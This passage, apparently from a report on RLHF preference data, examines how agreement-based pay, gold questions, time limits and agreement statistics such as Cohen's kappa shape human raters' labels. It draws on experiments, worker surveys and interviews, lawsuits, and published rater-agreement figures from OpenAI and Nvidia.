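In the second version, the payment table gave players no reason to prefer one sweet over another. They settled on gummy bears, apparently because these made up 55% of the sweets, and many said in the exit survey that they had done so deliberately. Raters whose pay depends on matching could likewise settle on the longer answer just because it wins slightly more often.

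The last two versions prevented most of this agreement but didn't bring back honesty. In the third, the researchers estimated that more than half the players answered almost at random, probably because they couldn't work out what the complicated rule rewarded. Some players in every version told the truth, but too few to make whole games honest.

In a comparison group, people played alone for a flat 90 cents a round. Two-thirds of them were truthful throughout, although lying would not have reduced their pay. Gao, Mao and colleagues conclude that paying for agreement can be harmful when telling the truth is about as easy as acting strategically.

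Faltings and colleagues object that the experiment was a game that took no real work, and that people rarely repeat the same round with the same partners in ordinary online work. The first objection is a good one, because players saw their sweet without any effort, so the bonus could only change what they reported. The instructions also allowed any claim, which no rating guideline would do. The experiment therefore shows what payment for agreement does to people who already have an opinion, such as a rater who has finished reading and is deciding whether to risk an unusual answer.

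The second point applies less to raters, who may work with the same reviewers for months, but audited raters learn more slowly than the players did. A typical game lasted five minutes, and players got feedback after each of 20 rounds. The careful rater in the worked example, with 5% of tasks audited, would need 100 hours to receive 20 verdicts. Consensus scoring that shows raters how the others voted on every pair would give them much the same information as the Halloween players had, about as quickly.

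### What gold items teach

Raters can't change the answer to a gold item by agreeing among themselves, but they can learn from it. Le and colleagues (2010) studied workers who answered training questions with known answers before judging whether search results were relevant. The mix of correct answers in the training questions shifted the workers' later answers. A company that trained workers mostly on relevant results would unintentionally teach them that "relevant" is usually the safe choice.

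The same could happen at the start of a preference project. In Labelbox's default setup, the first five items are gold. Suppose the longer answer is better in 70% of pairs and the company picks gold items at random. About one rater in six (0.7⁵, or 17%) will see the longer answer win all five times. If the software tells raters whether they were right, some will conclude that the company likes long answers. An even mix of longer and shorter winners removes this hint, but raters might then expect the shorter answer to win more often than it does.

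Gold items also stop working if raters can tell which they are. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018) found that workers who cooperate can recognise them. Suppose that 10% of the queue is gold, and that the rater from the worked example, who needs 5 minutes to judge by a surface cue and 15 to check the facts, checks the facts only on the gold items. A task then takes 6 minutes on average, so at $5 a task the rater earns $50 an hour, compared with $20 for someone who checks everything. The rater has a perfect quality score, but 18% of all their labels are wrong. A heavier penalty for failing gold items makes no difference, since this rater never fails one.

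Companies can respond by replacing gold items often, but each new one needs a reliable answer. Oleson and colleagues (2011) proposed generating them automatically by altering data that workers had already labelled, with people auditing the results to decide which alterations to make. This works best when an alteration has a predictable effect. For example, replacing a correct date with a wrong one makes an answer worse, but the effect of removing a paragraph from a letter of condolence is hard to predict.

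### The golden-questions experiment

Liu, Cai and colleagues looked for gold items that suit preference tasks, which they call golden questions. They argue that these should have a clear answer and look like the other tasks, since raters who can spot them will save their effort for them. An existing reward model does the selecting:

1. The model scores both answers to each pair, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the scores into p, the chance that a person would prefer the first answer.
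2. The company calculates the model's certainty as 2 × |½ − p|. This is 0 when the model can't choose and close to 1 when it has almost no doubt.
3. The pairs with the highest certainty become the gold items. The researchers suggest that human experts could then remove any unsuitable ones.

To test whether the model's certainty was a good guide, the researchers compared its choices with the recorded labels in six preference datasets. On the most certain tenth of the pairs, the two agreed more than 90% of the time in most of the datasets, and two other reward models showed a similar pattern. GPT-4 had supplied the labels for one of the six, so that comparison was between two models. At 90% agreement, if a company drew 20 gold items from such a group without a human check, about two would have an answer that contradicted the recorded label.

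They then recruited 90 people through Prolific. Each person compared nine pairs of answers from a safety dataset, in random order, and chose the safer answer in each pair. Two of the nine pairs were gold items. Everyone received a base payment, plus a bonus of half that amount if they got both gold items right. The task description warned that the gold items looked similar to the other questions.

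Half of the people received realistic gold items, the two pairs on which the reward model was most certain. A different reward model, trained on the same safety dataset, gave the better answer in each pair a probability above 0.9999, which is a lead of more than nine points in the Bradley-Terry formula. The other 45 people saw the same two pairs with an added instruction telling them that this was an attention check and which response to select for the bonus. Survey researchers often use instructions like this to catch people who aren't reading.

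The researchers measured accuracy on the other seven pairs, separating people who got both gold items right from those who missed at least one.

| Type of gold item | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The realistic items separated better raters from worse ones more sharply than the instructed items did. Raters who passed the realistic items got about 0.8 more of the seven pairs right than those who failed, compared with about 0.5 more for the instructed items. The difference between the two types is therefore less than a third of one pair. If ten of the 45 people in each group had failed, each failing group's average would rest on 70 labels, and chance alone could easily produce a difference that small.

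Two gold items are also very few. A rater who picks the right answer 90% of the time has a 19% chance of missing at least one of the two, while a rater who flips a coin has a 25% chance of passing both. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend a few tens of gold items, or up to a hundred.

They suggest that realistic gold items influence people's behaviour more. The experiment can't show that, because it had no group without a bonus. The realistic items also seem to have separated accurate people from less accurate ones better, rather than making everyone try harder. People who passed with realistic items were 1.9 points more accurate than those who passed in the instructed group, but people who failed were 2.2 points less accurate than those who failed in that group. If the realistic items had made everyone more careful, both figures should probably have gone up.

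The gold answers came from pairs on which an existing reward model was most certain, so raters passed by agreeing with an earlier model on easy cases. The seven scored pairs were also limited to those where a reward model gave a probability above 90% to the answer that earlier raters preferred. The accuracy figures therefore don't show how well anyone judged a difficult pair.

Easy pairs are a sensible way to catch raters who click at random, but a poor way to catch those who go by length or polish. In the worked example, the surface cue and the facts agree on 80% of pairs, so a rater who follows the cue would pass two randomly chosen gold items 64% of the time. However, a reward model is likely to be most certain when one answer is longer, clearer and also correct, and the cue-follower passes almost every pair like that. If the model has learned to overrate length, some of its confident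 choices may be wrong, and a careful rater who disagrees with them loses the bonus.

### Where paid agreement helps

Paying for agreement improved accuracy when people could expect to match others only by doing the work, as with the nouns and the map. It did not reliably improve accuracy when everyone had seen the same misleading number, and it led players to conform openly when they could settle on a fixed answer and watch one another give it. Only Faltings and colleagues changed the hint while keeping the task the same. The other studies differ from one another in many ways, so the pattern is plausible but not firmly established.

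When raters are paid for agreement, their earnings also depend on how their colleagues work. Suppose two raters each earn $1 whenever their judgements match, and the cue and the facts agree on 80% of pairs. If one rater always checks the facts, the other earns an average of $1 per pair by checking too and 80 cents by following the cue. If the first rater follows the cue, the other earns $1 by following it too and 80 cents by checking, which also takes three times as long. A consensus bonus can therefore strengthen good habits in a team that already has them, but in a hurried team the only careful member would earn more by following the cue.

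The effect of a matching bonus also depends on the type of question, and one project can contain several types. If one answer to a coding question crashes, anyone who runs it will see the crash, so the bonus can encourage raters to do the work. But specialists and people with unusual tastes, as in the tax and condolence-letter examples, would still lose money by answering honestly. Shah and Zhou (2016) proposed a payment rule for gold items that encourages workers to answer only when they are confident and skip the rest. A skip button would let an ordinary rater pass the tax question to someone who knows the law, as long as the platform pays enough for skipped tasks that raters can afford to admit they don't know.

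## What raters report in surveys and interviews

Most of the experiments ended before raters could learn a reviewer's habits. Raters who have spent months on one platform have had that chance, and some have talked about the work with researchers and reporters. They describe time limits and unexplained scores in detail but have said very little about choosing answers to please the reviewer.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* is one of the most detailed sources for the United States. The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which organises Google's staff and contractors, carried out the study with TechEquity, a non-profit that campaigns on technology and inequality. Between April and July 2025, they surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. The respondents worked for 28 companies, most often TELUS, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize.

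The median wage was $15 an hour and the median week had 29 paid hours, which comes to $22,620 a year. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30% said their employer paid them for this time. Someone with the median wage and hours who waits another eight hours unpaid earns less than $12 for each hour at the computer.

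### Who answered the survey

AWU-CWA and TechEquity tested the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and circulated it through workers' networks. People with a grievance had more reason to respond, but many data workers have signed confidentiality agreements and fear for their jobs, which may have kept away some of those with the worst experiences. The percentages describe the 160 people who chose to answer, and nobody knows how well that group represents the rest of the workforce. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

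The respondents also did many different jobs, including evaluating chatbot answers, rating search results, writing content and checking material for safety. A few of the published figures are inconsistent. Independent contractors make up 23% of the sample in one place and 19% in another, and the text describes 31% as "nearly a quarter". The union also has a stake in the results, because it is trying to organise these workers and wants policymakers to support them. The survey is therefore better evidence of the problems raters face than of how common those problems are.

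### Five minutes for a three-hour video

Of the respondents, 69% had to meet an average estimated time. More than half of those, or over a third of the whole sample, said it was often too short to do the task accurately.

A TELUS worker who checks YouTube videos against the site's rules told the interviewers that a video might last three hours while the timer allowed five minutes. A worker who took ten minutes would be paid for only five. At the $14 an hour that two other TELUS workers mentioned, that would cut the real wage to $7 an hour, and the worker would still have time to watch less than 6% of the video at normal speed. A former Outlier worker described having five minutes to read an essay-length answer, grade it and write feedback.

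Raters in the earlier worked example had to choose between the surface cue and the facts, but real raters can sometimes skip a task. More than 60% said they skipped or escalated tasks at least occasionally because the time allowance was too short, and a third said they did so frequently every week. Skipping avoids a bad label at first, but if every rater has the same allowance, the task may be passed along until it reaches someone willing to rush it.

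According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google made it harder for raters to skip tasks in late 2024. It had encouraged them to leave specialised answers to someone with more knowledge, but now encouraged them to rate the parts they understood. An ordinary rater given the tax question from the section on paying for agreement understands an answer's layout and tone but not the law. Raters are therefore likely to rely most on surface cues when judging specialised answers, where those cues are least reliable.

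Raters for Google had described similar pressure two years earlier. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* summarises a 2023 Bloomberg investigation into contractors at Appen and Accenture who reviewed answers from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. They sometimes had as little as three minutes per task, and some earned as little as $14 an hour. Google instructed them to grade some answers using what they already knew or a quick web search, and its guidelines said "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." In one training example, they had to judge Bard's advice on doses of lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. Raters who made quick judgements under those guidelines were doing what Google had asked.

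Some raters still had short time limits in 2025. A worker at Digitive, which supplies staff to GlobalLogic for Google projects, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she checks facts all day and has five minutes per task. Another Digitive worker recalled a meeting where the man in charge of rating projects for Google warned staff that they would lose their jobs if they didn't work faster, because the company had not yet secured the project.

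That warning suggests that supervisors are under pressure too. *Making Data Work Count* (2023) describes teams in which the client and the annotation company run a trial to agree how much work a person can do in an hour. Clients often then demand more, and team leaders push back against targets they consider unrealistic. Their senior managers have a reason not to resist too hard, because they are trying to sell the same client more work.

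An annotator interviewed for *Whose AI Dream?* (2022) saw the daily workload rise from 30 items to 40, then 50 and finally 65. Over an eight-hour day, that would cut the time per item from 16 minutes to about seven. The study is about data labelling in general, so it shows how companies set targets but not how a particular target affects a comparison of two chatbot answers.

### When the clock runs out

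Platforms that recruit doctors, lawyers and other professionals advertise much higher pay. Outlier offers doctors in the United States up to $180 an hour, according to a report by the Argentine news site Infobae on an essay by Yale researcher Julián Posada. But workers on such platforms complain about time limits too.

The Turkish news site Bianet interviewed a communications consultant it calls Victoria for a 2026 article on these platforms. One of them had hired her to work for a leading AI lab. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time for each task, and she could earn nothing for tasks that ran over. The number of people on the project also tripled. Her billed hours fell from 20 a week to a total of three over her final two weeks, and she left after a little more than two months.

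Reporters for AlgorithmWatch did more than 50 in-depth interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors. Outlier's contractors work with an on-screen timer and have to pause it even to go to the toilet. When the time for a task runs out, they can abandon the task or continue at a reduced rate. On some projects they earn nothing if the extra time runs out too. A teacher with a PhD spent two hours reworking a document after the system flagged two problems. The teacher fixed one but could not identify the other before time ran out, and so faced earning nothing.

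A deadline like this can put more pay at risk than a cap on paid minutes. The TELUS worker who takes ten minutes instead of five earns half the hourly rate, while an Outlier contractor who misses a one-hour deadline can lose the whole hour's pay. A contractor who notices a doubtful claim with five minutes left may have to choose between checking it and getting paid. The former Outlier worker who had five minutes for an essay-length answer also had tasks that allowed two hours to make a model fail and paid nothing if it didn't. Those terms could tempt a contractor to report a borderline answer as a failure.

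The reporter Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 platform workers, and almost all of them described rising demands, less time per task and falling pay, Infobae reports. A designer who labelled videos for Meta earned $21 an hour until the project ended. Days later the same work reappeared under another name at $16 an hour. Mercor, a platform that supplies experts to OpenAI and Anthropic, suddenly dismissed thousands of data labellers in 2025 and rehired them for a similar project at much lower pay, according to Futurism. Pay cuts also weaken a company's control over its raters, because they have less to lose if it closes their accounts.

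Reporters writing about bad conditions will mostly hear from raters who have experienced them, but some raters are happier. In a Wall Street Journal article that Mint republished, a former motoring journalist spends 20 to 30 hours a week criticising AI-written news articles for Mercor. He finds the work challenging and thinks it has improved his writing. A lawyer in the same article calls the work rewarding. An extract from Dzieza's feature on Longreads mentions a playwright who earns $10,000 a month.

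### Monitoring, lawsuits and the companies' replies

Mercor requires its contractors to install time-tracking software. A spokeswoman said the software ensures that people work during the hours they bill and don't use AI to criticise the AI, which some had done, according to Mint. Some contractors consider the surveillance intrusive, and Moneywise, citing Bloomberg, quotes a complaint about being "treated like cattle". Such software can record that a contractor had the right window open, but not how carefully they read it.

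Some of the complaints about pay and monitoring have reached court:

- **Scale AI.** In April 2026, Outlier's parent company agreed with other defendants to pay $12.5 million to settle *McKinney v. Scale AI*, a case about unpaid wages and expenses. The defendants deny breaking the law and say the workers were independent contractors. Infobae reports that the judge had not yet ruled on final approval by 17 November.
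- **Mercor.** In *White v. Mercor*, a Texas case, the plaintiffs accuse the company of wrongly classifying professionals as contractors, watching their screens and deducting hours before paying them. Mercor asked the court to send the claims to individual arbitration. The court ruled on that request on 12 November, but the text was not yet public four days later.
- **Surge AI.** The company behind DataAnnotation faces class-action claims of wage theft and misclassification, according to Bianet.

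Scale AI settled without admitting the claims, and the accusations against Mercor and Surge remain unproven. These cases are about wages and employment status, so even a judgment for the workers would be little evidence of the quality of their labels.

Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but did not answer its specific questions. Its general manager has said that contributors earned hundreds of millions of dollars within a year and describes the work as a flexible way to earn extra income. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025, The Nation) quotes Google as saying that Hitachi, GlobalLogic's parent company, is responsible for the conditions of its workers. GlobalLogic declined to comment.

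Google gave a similar answer in September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, after WIRED reported layoffs among its contractors. More than 200 people lost their work without warning, Goreja (2025) reports in Business Standard, and GlobalLogic cut the most jobs. Some of those laid off believed it was because they had complained about pay. Google's replies are about who employs the raters and do not address whether five minutes is long enough to check an answer.

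### Scores without reasons

AWU-CWA and TechEquity asked whether employers clearly stated the metrics that workers must meet to stay in good standing. Of the respondents, 14% said the metrics were completely clear, 50% somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. One worker who had used several platforms said the platforms typically did not explain why they had rejected a task, and asked how anyone could improve without knowing that.

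Workers can also lose their accounts without learning why. In the survey, 31% had experienced a suspension, and 88% of those workers were not paid during it. A former Outlier worker got a notice about violating community guidelines, then what looked like an automated reply from the support team. The worker went three months without work before a manager who knew them had the account restored. Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk, said the platform explains little about suspensions to keep out scammers. This secrecy also stops honest raters from correcting their mistakes.

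*A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* (Huynh, Bigham and Eskenazi, 2021) reports that some customers on Mechanical Turk reject work in bulk when the results aren't what they expected. The customer's own poor instructions or low pay are sometimes to blame, but the rejections lower the approval scores of good and bad workers alike. Workers who experience this learn that it is risky to give a customer surprising results.

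Complaints about scores don't prove that the scores were wrong. DataAnnotation (2025) argues on its blog that perfect reviews of a platform should make people suspicious, because workers would love a platform that accepted everyone and approved all their work. The company has its own reputation to protect, but even a platform that checks work fairly will annoy some of the people who fail.

One former Outlier worker, an expert in business, described being marked down by a reviewer who was not an expert in the subject, much like the physicist with a generalist reviewer in the earlier example. The worker could appeal, but managers often discouraged appeals because they took too much labour. They told workers that it was "a numbers game" and that they should raise their average by producing more good work. The worker also said that the projects were subjective, although the company liked to call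 them objective. A worker who follows the managers' advice keeps the bad mark and has a reason to avoid another, which might mean holding back expertise that the reviewer can't follow.

High accuracy targets make each disputed mark harder to offset. A GlobalLogic rater in Texas told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that raters had to reach 97% accuracy, using guidelines that did not cover the range of AI answers they saw each day. At that target, a rater needs 33 passes to make up for one failure.

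If GlobalLogic counts agreement with a reviewer as accuracy, its 97% target would be very hard to reach on subjective tasks. In Liu and colleagues' simple model, a careful and honest rater would match the reviewer 97% of the time only on pairs where about 98.5% of people prefer the same answer. The target is therefore realistic only if nearly every task has a clear answer or reviewers accept any reasonable choice. Otherwise, raters could reach it only by learning their reviewer's tastes.

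### Thinking like the client

The closest evidence that workers try to predict the checker's answer comes from *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), a study of outsourced data work from before the boom in chatbot training. Managers at a company in Argentina constantly encouraged workers to think about "what the client might want". The study also examines messages to workers that treat an answer as accurate if it matches what the client believes to be true. Some of these messages threatened workers with a ban or loss of pay for a task.

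These workers predicted the client's opinion because their managers told them to. Developers may also want raters to do this. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI selected raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers.

Raters rarely deal with the client directly, though. In *Whose AI Dream?*, teams had one quality checker for every four or five annotators, and work usually went through three rounds of checks before delivery. Only problems that the annotators, checkers and team leaders could not settle reached the client. In practice, annotators followed the checker's idea of what the client wanted. The finished data was about 98% accurate. If the checkers corrected labels as well as scoring them, the data would reflect the checkers' views even where the annotators had been honest.

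Workers may also adopt the reviewer's view without noticing. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, describe several weeks of fieldwork at two image-labelling companies. People higher up imposed arbitrary categories on the annotators, and those involved largely came to see the categories as natural. An annotator who sees them this way could honestly say they never try to guess the reviewer's answer, because they think that answer is right.

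Content moderators, who decide whether material breaks a company's rules, are scored in a similar way. At GlobalLogic, according to Fraizer, moderators must maintain 97% accuracy but may not ask one another too many questions. When a rule is unclear and colleagues can't help, the checker's past decisions become the best guide to the next one. But moderators are supposed to apply the company's policy whatever they think of it, while a rater who compares two letters of condolence is usually supposed to say which one is better.

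Victoria and her colleagues had a strong motive to please their reviewers because, according to Bianet, they openly worried that one poorly rated task would end their contracts. But the scoring criteria kept changing, and team leaders rarely answered questions about them. One team leader wrote "No DMs!" on their profile. Workers who don't know what the reviewer wants can't deliberately supply it, so unclear scores make reviewers' preferences harder to predict while making raters more anxious. A graduate in Germany who worked for Outlier told AlgorithmWatch about long periods without tasks or feedback, which left that rater with little to learn from.

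None of the raters quoted here describes choosing an answer they believed was worse because a reviewer would prefer it. This may be rare, or it may go unreported. The interviewers mostly asked about pay and conditions, and a rater who admitted to it could lose their account. Raters could also easily overlook the habit if it feels like following the guidelines.

Researchers could use an anonymous survey, like the one John and colleagues gave psychologists, to ask raters more directly how often they had submitted an answer they disagreed with and whether they had expected the reviewer to prefer it. Until someone does this, the evidence that raters knowingly match reviewers consists mostly of their motive to do so and managers' instructions to think like the client.

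### When nobody is likely to check

Raters also say little about easing off when they don't expect a check. The best evidence on this comes from Chandler and Kapelner's experiment, in which some people labelled medical images after learning that their work would be thrown away. *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012) reports that they were 7.2% less likely than workers who received no explanation to mark cells within two pixels of their true centres. The drop was similar in the United States and India.

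The paper attributes the drop to the workers knowing that nobody would check their labels. But the workers also knew that nobody would use the labels, and people may be careless with pointless work even when someone checks it. Labels from platform raters, by contrast, may train a model whether or not a reviewer checks them.

The Mercor contractors who used AI to criticise AI may have been reducing their effort in this way, but the only account of what they did comes from the company. Nobody has published their reasons or said how closely reviewers were checking their work. They might have wanted to save time, or they might have thought the AI's criticism would score better than their own.

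### What happens to the label afterwards

Raters can describe how they worked, but they can't see how their labels affected a model. Outlier's contractors often don't know which company they are working for, because clients and projects have code names such as Cabbage Patch. AlgorithmWatch reports that Outlier forbids them to discuss who they suspect the client is. Raters also usually can't tell whether the developer kept, corrected or discarded a label.

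Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at Accenture who works on Google projects, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that when the client complains about a mistake, it wants the writers to prove that the client's own AI tool made it. To do that, they search through the document's version history. Preference labels are harder to trace, because a trained model has no version history showing what each label changed. A rater who remembers rushing a comparison can't tell whether it caused a chatbot's later mistake.

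## What developers and vendors publish about rater agreement

Unlike raters, developers can compare raters' labels with each other and with their own researchers' choices. Some have published the results, including OpenAI in several papers between 2019 and 2022, when its models were much weaker than today's and it was still working out how to collect preference labels.

### OpenAI's raters, 2019 to 2022

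In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a language model on raters' choices among four short texts. Scale AI supplied the freelancers and checked their work with gold items, which it selected because several trusted raters agreed on them. Freelancers who did badly on these items lost the work.

Two of the researchers later labelled a sample of 100 items themselves. Two people choosing at random among four texts would agree 25% of the time.

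| Who agreed with whom | Choosing the happiest continuation of a story | Choosing the best summary of a Reddit post |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a rater | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

If raters were applying the researchers' standard less carefully, they should agree with a researcher more often than with another rater, because a rater and a researcher make a pair with only one careless person. This happened with the stories. With the summaries, raters agreed with each other more than with the researchers, which suggests that they shared a different standard. The margins of error are up to five points, so the difference might be partly chance.

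The researchers had a good idea of what that standard was. Raters strongly preferred summaries that copied whole sentences from the original over summaries written by people. Copied sentences are nearly always accurate, and Ziegler and colleagues point out that raters who mainly checked for copying could work quickly. The quality checks did not catch this. But the instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying as a fault, so these raters may have thought they were doing the job properly.

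For its next paper, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors, dealt with them directly and paid them by the hour, regardless of how many summaries they judged. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, its blog post about the project, explains that the earlier raters had often given high marks to summaries the researchers considered average.

Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, describe the process:

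1. The researchers compared many summaries themselves, discussed their disagreements with a few raters, and then wrote the instructions.
2. New raters did paid training. On some items they saw straight away which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who met a minimum for speed and for agreement with the researchers.
3. Before seeing the original post, raters wrote down what each summary seemed to say. They then compared the two summaries on a nine-point scale.
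4. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so that the researchers could compare raters and show them where they had disagreed.
5. The researchers held office hours and video calls, kept the good raters for the whole project, and fired the weakest.

On the summaries the researchers had labelled most, raters agreed with them 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. OpenAI had chosen and trained these raters to agree with its researchers, so the 77% partly measures how well the selection and training worked. The raters' job was therefore close to predicting the researchers' judgements. They were paid by the hour, but the speed requirement still put some pressure on them to work fast.

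*WebGPT* (2021), a paper on a model that answered questions by searching the web, reports that its contractors were also paid by the hour. Most of the 56 came from Surge AI. Applicants did a paid trial of a few hours, and the researchers checked their work by hand. The researchers also did about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to all the raters, who agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with one another 73% of the time. A comparison took about ten minutes on average, twice the time one Google rater was given for fact-checking in 2025. Five contractors produced about half the data used to train the model.

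To train InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that these raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group, whose labels OpenAI did not use for training, agreed 77.3% of the time.

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, lists agreement with other raters and with experts as standard criteria for screening raters.

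### Mercor's case for hourly pay

Mercor advises its clients to pay raters by the hour, at least when a project is starting, and reports that many of the top labs it works with do so. Its main reasons are:

- Raters on a piece rate take shortcuts, hurry through the instructions and do the minimum needed to avoid being disciplined.
- They also choose the easier tasks. If half the pairs take 5 minutes and half take 15, a rater who earns $5 a task makes $30 an hour by doing them all and $60 an hour by skipping the long ones. The developer then gets few labels for its hardest questions.
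- Instructions change often, and each change alters the time a task takes, so the client and the vendor have to negotiate the price again.
- A vendor that sells finished tasks at a fixed price gains by finding the cheapest labour, reviewing as little as possible and keeping quiet about both.

Mercor also argues that saving 10% on each item is trivial compared with the cost of retraining a model because of bad data.

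Mercor has a commercial interest in this advice because it takes a fixed percentage of what raters earn. If the fee were 30%, a rater on $20 an hour would earn the company $1.50 by spending 15 minutes on a comparison and 50 cents by spending 5 minutes. Mercor acknowledges that vendors paid this way may also recommend people who are more qualified and expensive than the work requires. It offers no measurements of label quality under the two kinds of pay.

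Still, the argument about shortcuts is consistent with the economic theory and the factory experiment in Fujian, neither of which depends on Mercor's fee. The advice is less helpful on how to stop raters working slowly. Mercor suggests capping the paid time per task, which is effectively a time allowance, but warns that a cap discourages people from taking on complex tasks. It also suggests a bonus for each finished task, but admits this can lead to rushing.

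### Why agreement is not accuracy

More accurate raters can agree with each other less often. For example, if each pair of answers has a right choice and the longer answer is right 80% of the time, two raters who always pick the longer answer agree on every pair, including the 20% they both get wrong. Two raters who check the facts independently and are each right 90% of the time agree on only 82% of pairs, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%.

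Researchers often report Cohen's kappa instead of simple agreement. The formula is

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It is useful when one label is much more common than the other. Two people who each call 95% of answers safe without reading them will agree on 90.5% by chance, so their kappa is 0.

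Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, but not for agreement that arises because raters rely on the same surface cue. If the company shuffles the order of the two answers, chance agreement is 50%, and raters who follow the same cue can still have a high kappa.

| Two raters | How often each is right | How often they agree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pick the longer answer | 80% | 100% | 1.00 |
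| Both check the facts separately | 90% | 82% | 0.64 |
| One checks the facts, one picks the longer answer | 90% and 80% | 74% | 0.48 |
| Both guess | 50% | 50% | 0.00 |

The third row assumes that the careful rater's mistakes are unrelated to length. On that assumption, if four raters on a team go by length and one checks the facts, the careful rater agrees with colleagues 74% of the time while the others average 93.5%, so a company that drops the rater with the lowest agreement would drop the best one.

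The formula can't prevent this because it doesn't use the right answer. If the company recorded each choice as "longer" or "shorter", the cue-followers' kappa would be undefined (0 divided by 0). But the company would have to suspect in advance that raters were choosing by length, as with Dasgupta and Ghosh's formula.

The OpenAI figures are equally hard to interpret. Two independent raters who are each right 84% of the time will agree on 73% of pairs. Two raters who pick the longer answer on the 46% of pairs where the difference in length is obvious, and guess on the rest, will also agree on 73%, but they will be right only 64% of the time. If the question is a matter of taste, 73% agreement may mean that people have different tastes.

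Stiennon and colleagues also found that agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77% when they used the most common label from three raters instead of one rater's label. Combining labels reduces mistakes that raters make separately, but not mistakes they share. If all the mistakes had been separate, and the researchers had been as accurate as the raters, agreement should have risen to about 78%. Most of the raters' mistakes therefore seem to have been separate, though this comparison would not reveal mistakes that the researchers also made.

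OpenAI also found that leaving out raters with poor agreement did not make the reward model more accurate. It had already fired its weakest raters, so the result is little evidence about the effect of keeping raters who click at random. But the finding suggests that among reasonably competent raters, a low agreement score is a weak reason to discard someone's work.

### What Nvidia's filter does to the score

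The chipmaker Nvidia, which also develops AI models, has published a much larger set of preference labels. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), over 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions judged more than 40,000 pairs of answers. Scale AI managed the raters for general, science and coding questions, and the company Translated managed those for other languages. Science questions went to people with relevant degrees, and coding questions to people who had worked as software engineers. Raters could search the internet but not use a language model, and they had to justify each choice in one or two sentences.

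Wang and colleagues regard earlier public datasets as lower in quality, including HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022. They blame weak models, simple prompts, and crowdworkers or volunteers with few quality controls. They were presenting a competing dataset, but their own controls were certainly stricter:

- Three to five raters judged each pair on a six-point scale, from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero.
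- If any rater marked both answers as invalid, the researchers removed the pair.
- Otherwise they kept the three verdicts that agreed most and discarded the others.
- If those three still differed by more than two points, they removed the pair.

They report a weighted kappa of 0.89 and attribute it to strict recruitment, quality control and this filtering. Weighted kappa counts a large disagreement as worse than a small one. It is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared gap between two raters' verdicts to the average squared gap expected by chance.

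The filtering alone can produce a score that high. Suppose five people ignore the answers and click one of the six verdicts at random. At least three of them would favour the same answer, and verdicts on the same side are never more than two points apart, so the researchers would never remove a pair for disagreement. Among the three closest verdicts, the average squared gap would be about 1.03, compared with the 9.12 expected by chance. The weighted kappa would be 0.89 (1 − 1.03 / 9.12).

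Nvidia's raters were clearly not clicking at random. Reward models trained on their labels scored about ten percentage points higher than the best earlier ones on two benchmarks, which would be impossible with random labels. This performance is much better evidence of quality than the kappa, because the same rule for removing pairs would leave a weighted kappa of 0.83 even with only three random raters per pair. The rule would remove 72% of the pairs in that case, so the share of pairs removed would also be informative.

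The filter also treats the minority as mistaken. If only two of five raters notice the repealed rule in the earlier tax example, it keeps the other three raters' answers. It would do the same if the two had misread the question, which is probably more common. The agreement score can't show how often each happens.

### How annotation teams use agreement

Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Problems with Proxies*, interviewed 52 requesters, people who had posted tasks for AI projects on platforms such as Mechanical Turk. The requesters knew very little about the workers, so they relied on indirect signs of quality. Many admitted only workers with a high approval rating, with one requester setting the minimum at 95% and another at 99%. The required number of past tasks ranged from 50 to 1,000. Some requesters looked for suspicious patterns of clicks, and some went by instinct.

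Some requesters treated the most common answer as correct and rejected work that differed from it. Rejections also lower a worker's approval rating, so a worker who needs a rating of at least 99% must get 99 approvals to make up for each rejection.

Requesters also had little basis for judging how long a task should take. Of those who explained their method, 12 made a rough guess, nine timed their colleagues, and only three ran a formal trial with workers. Eleven of them set the pay at an arbitrary figure, such as 50 cents. Most of the 52 requesters were academic researchers. Students on a university course found them through their own contacts and interviewed them, so the figures are weak evidence about large AI companies.

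Teams also pursue high agreement because other people expect it. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects, nine as managers. Most interviewees had calculated agreement and tried to raise it, although several said high agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels. They felt they needed a high figure for others to accept their data. One described "a gap between what is publishable" and what researchers ought to be doing.

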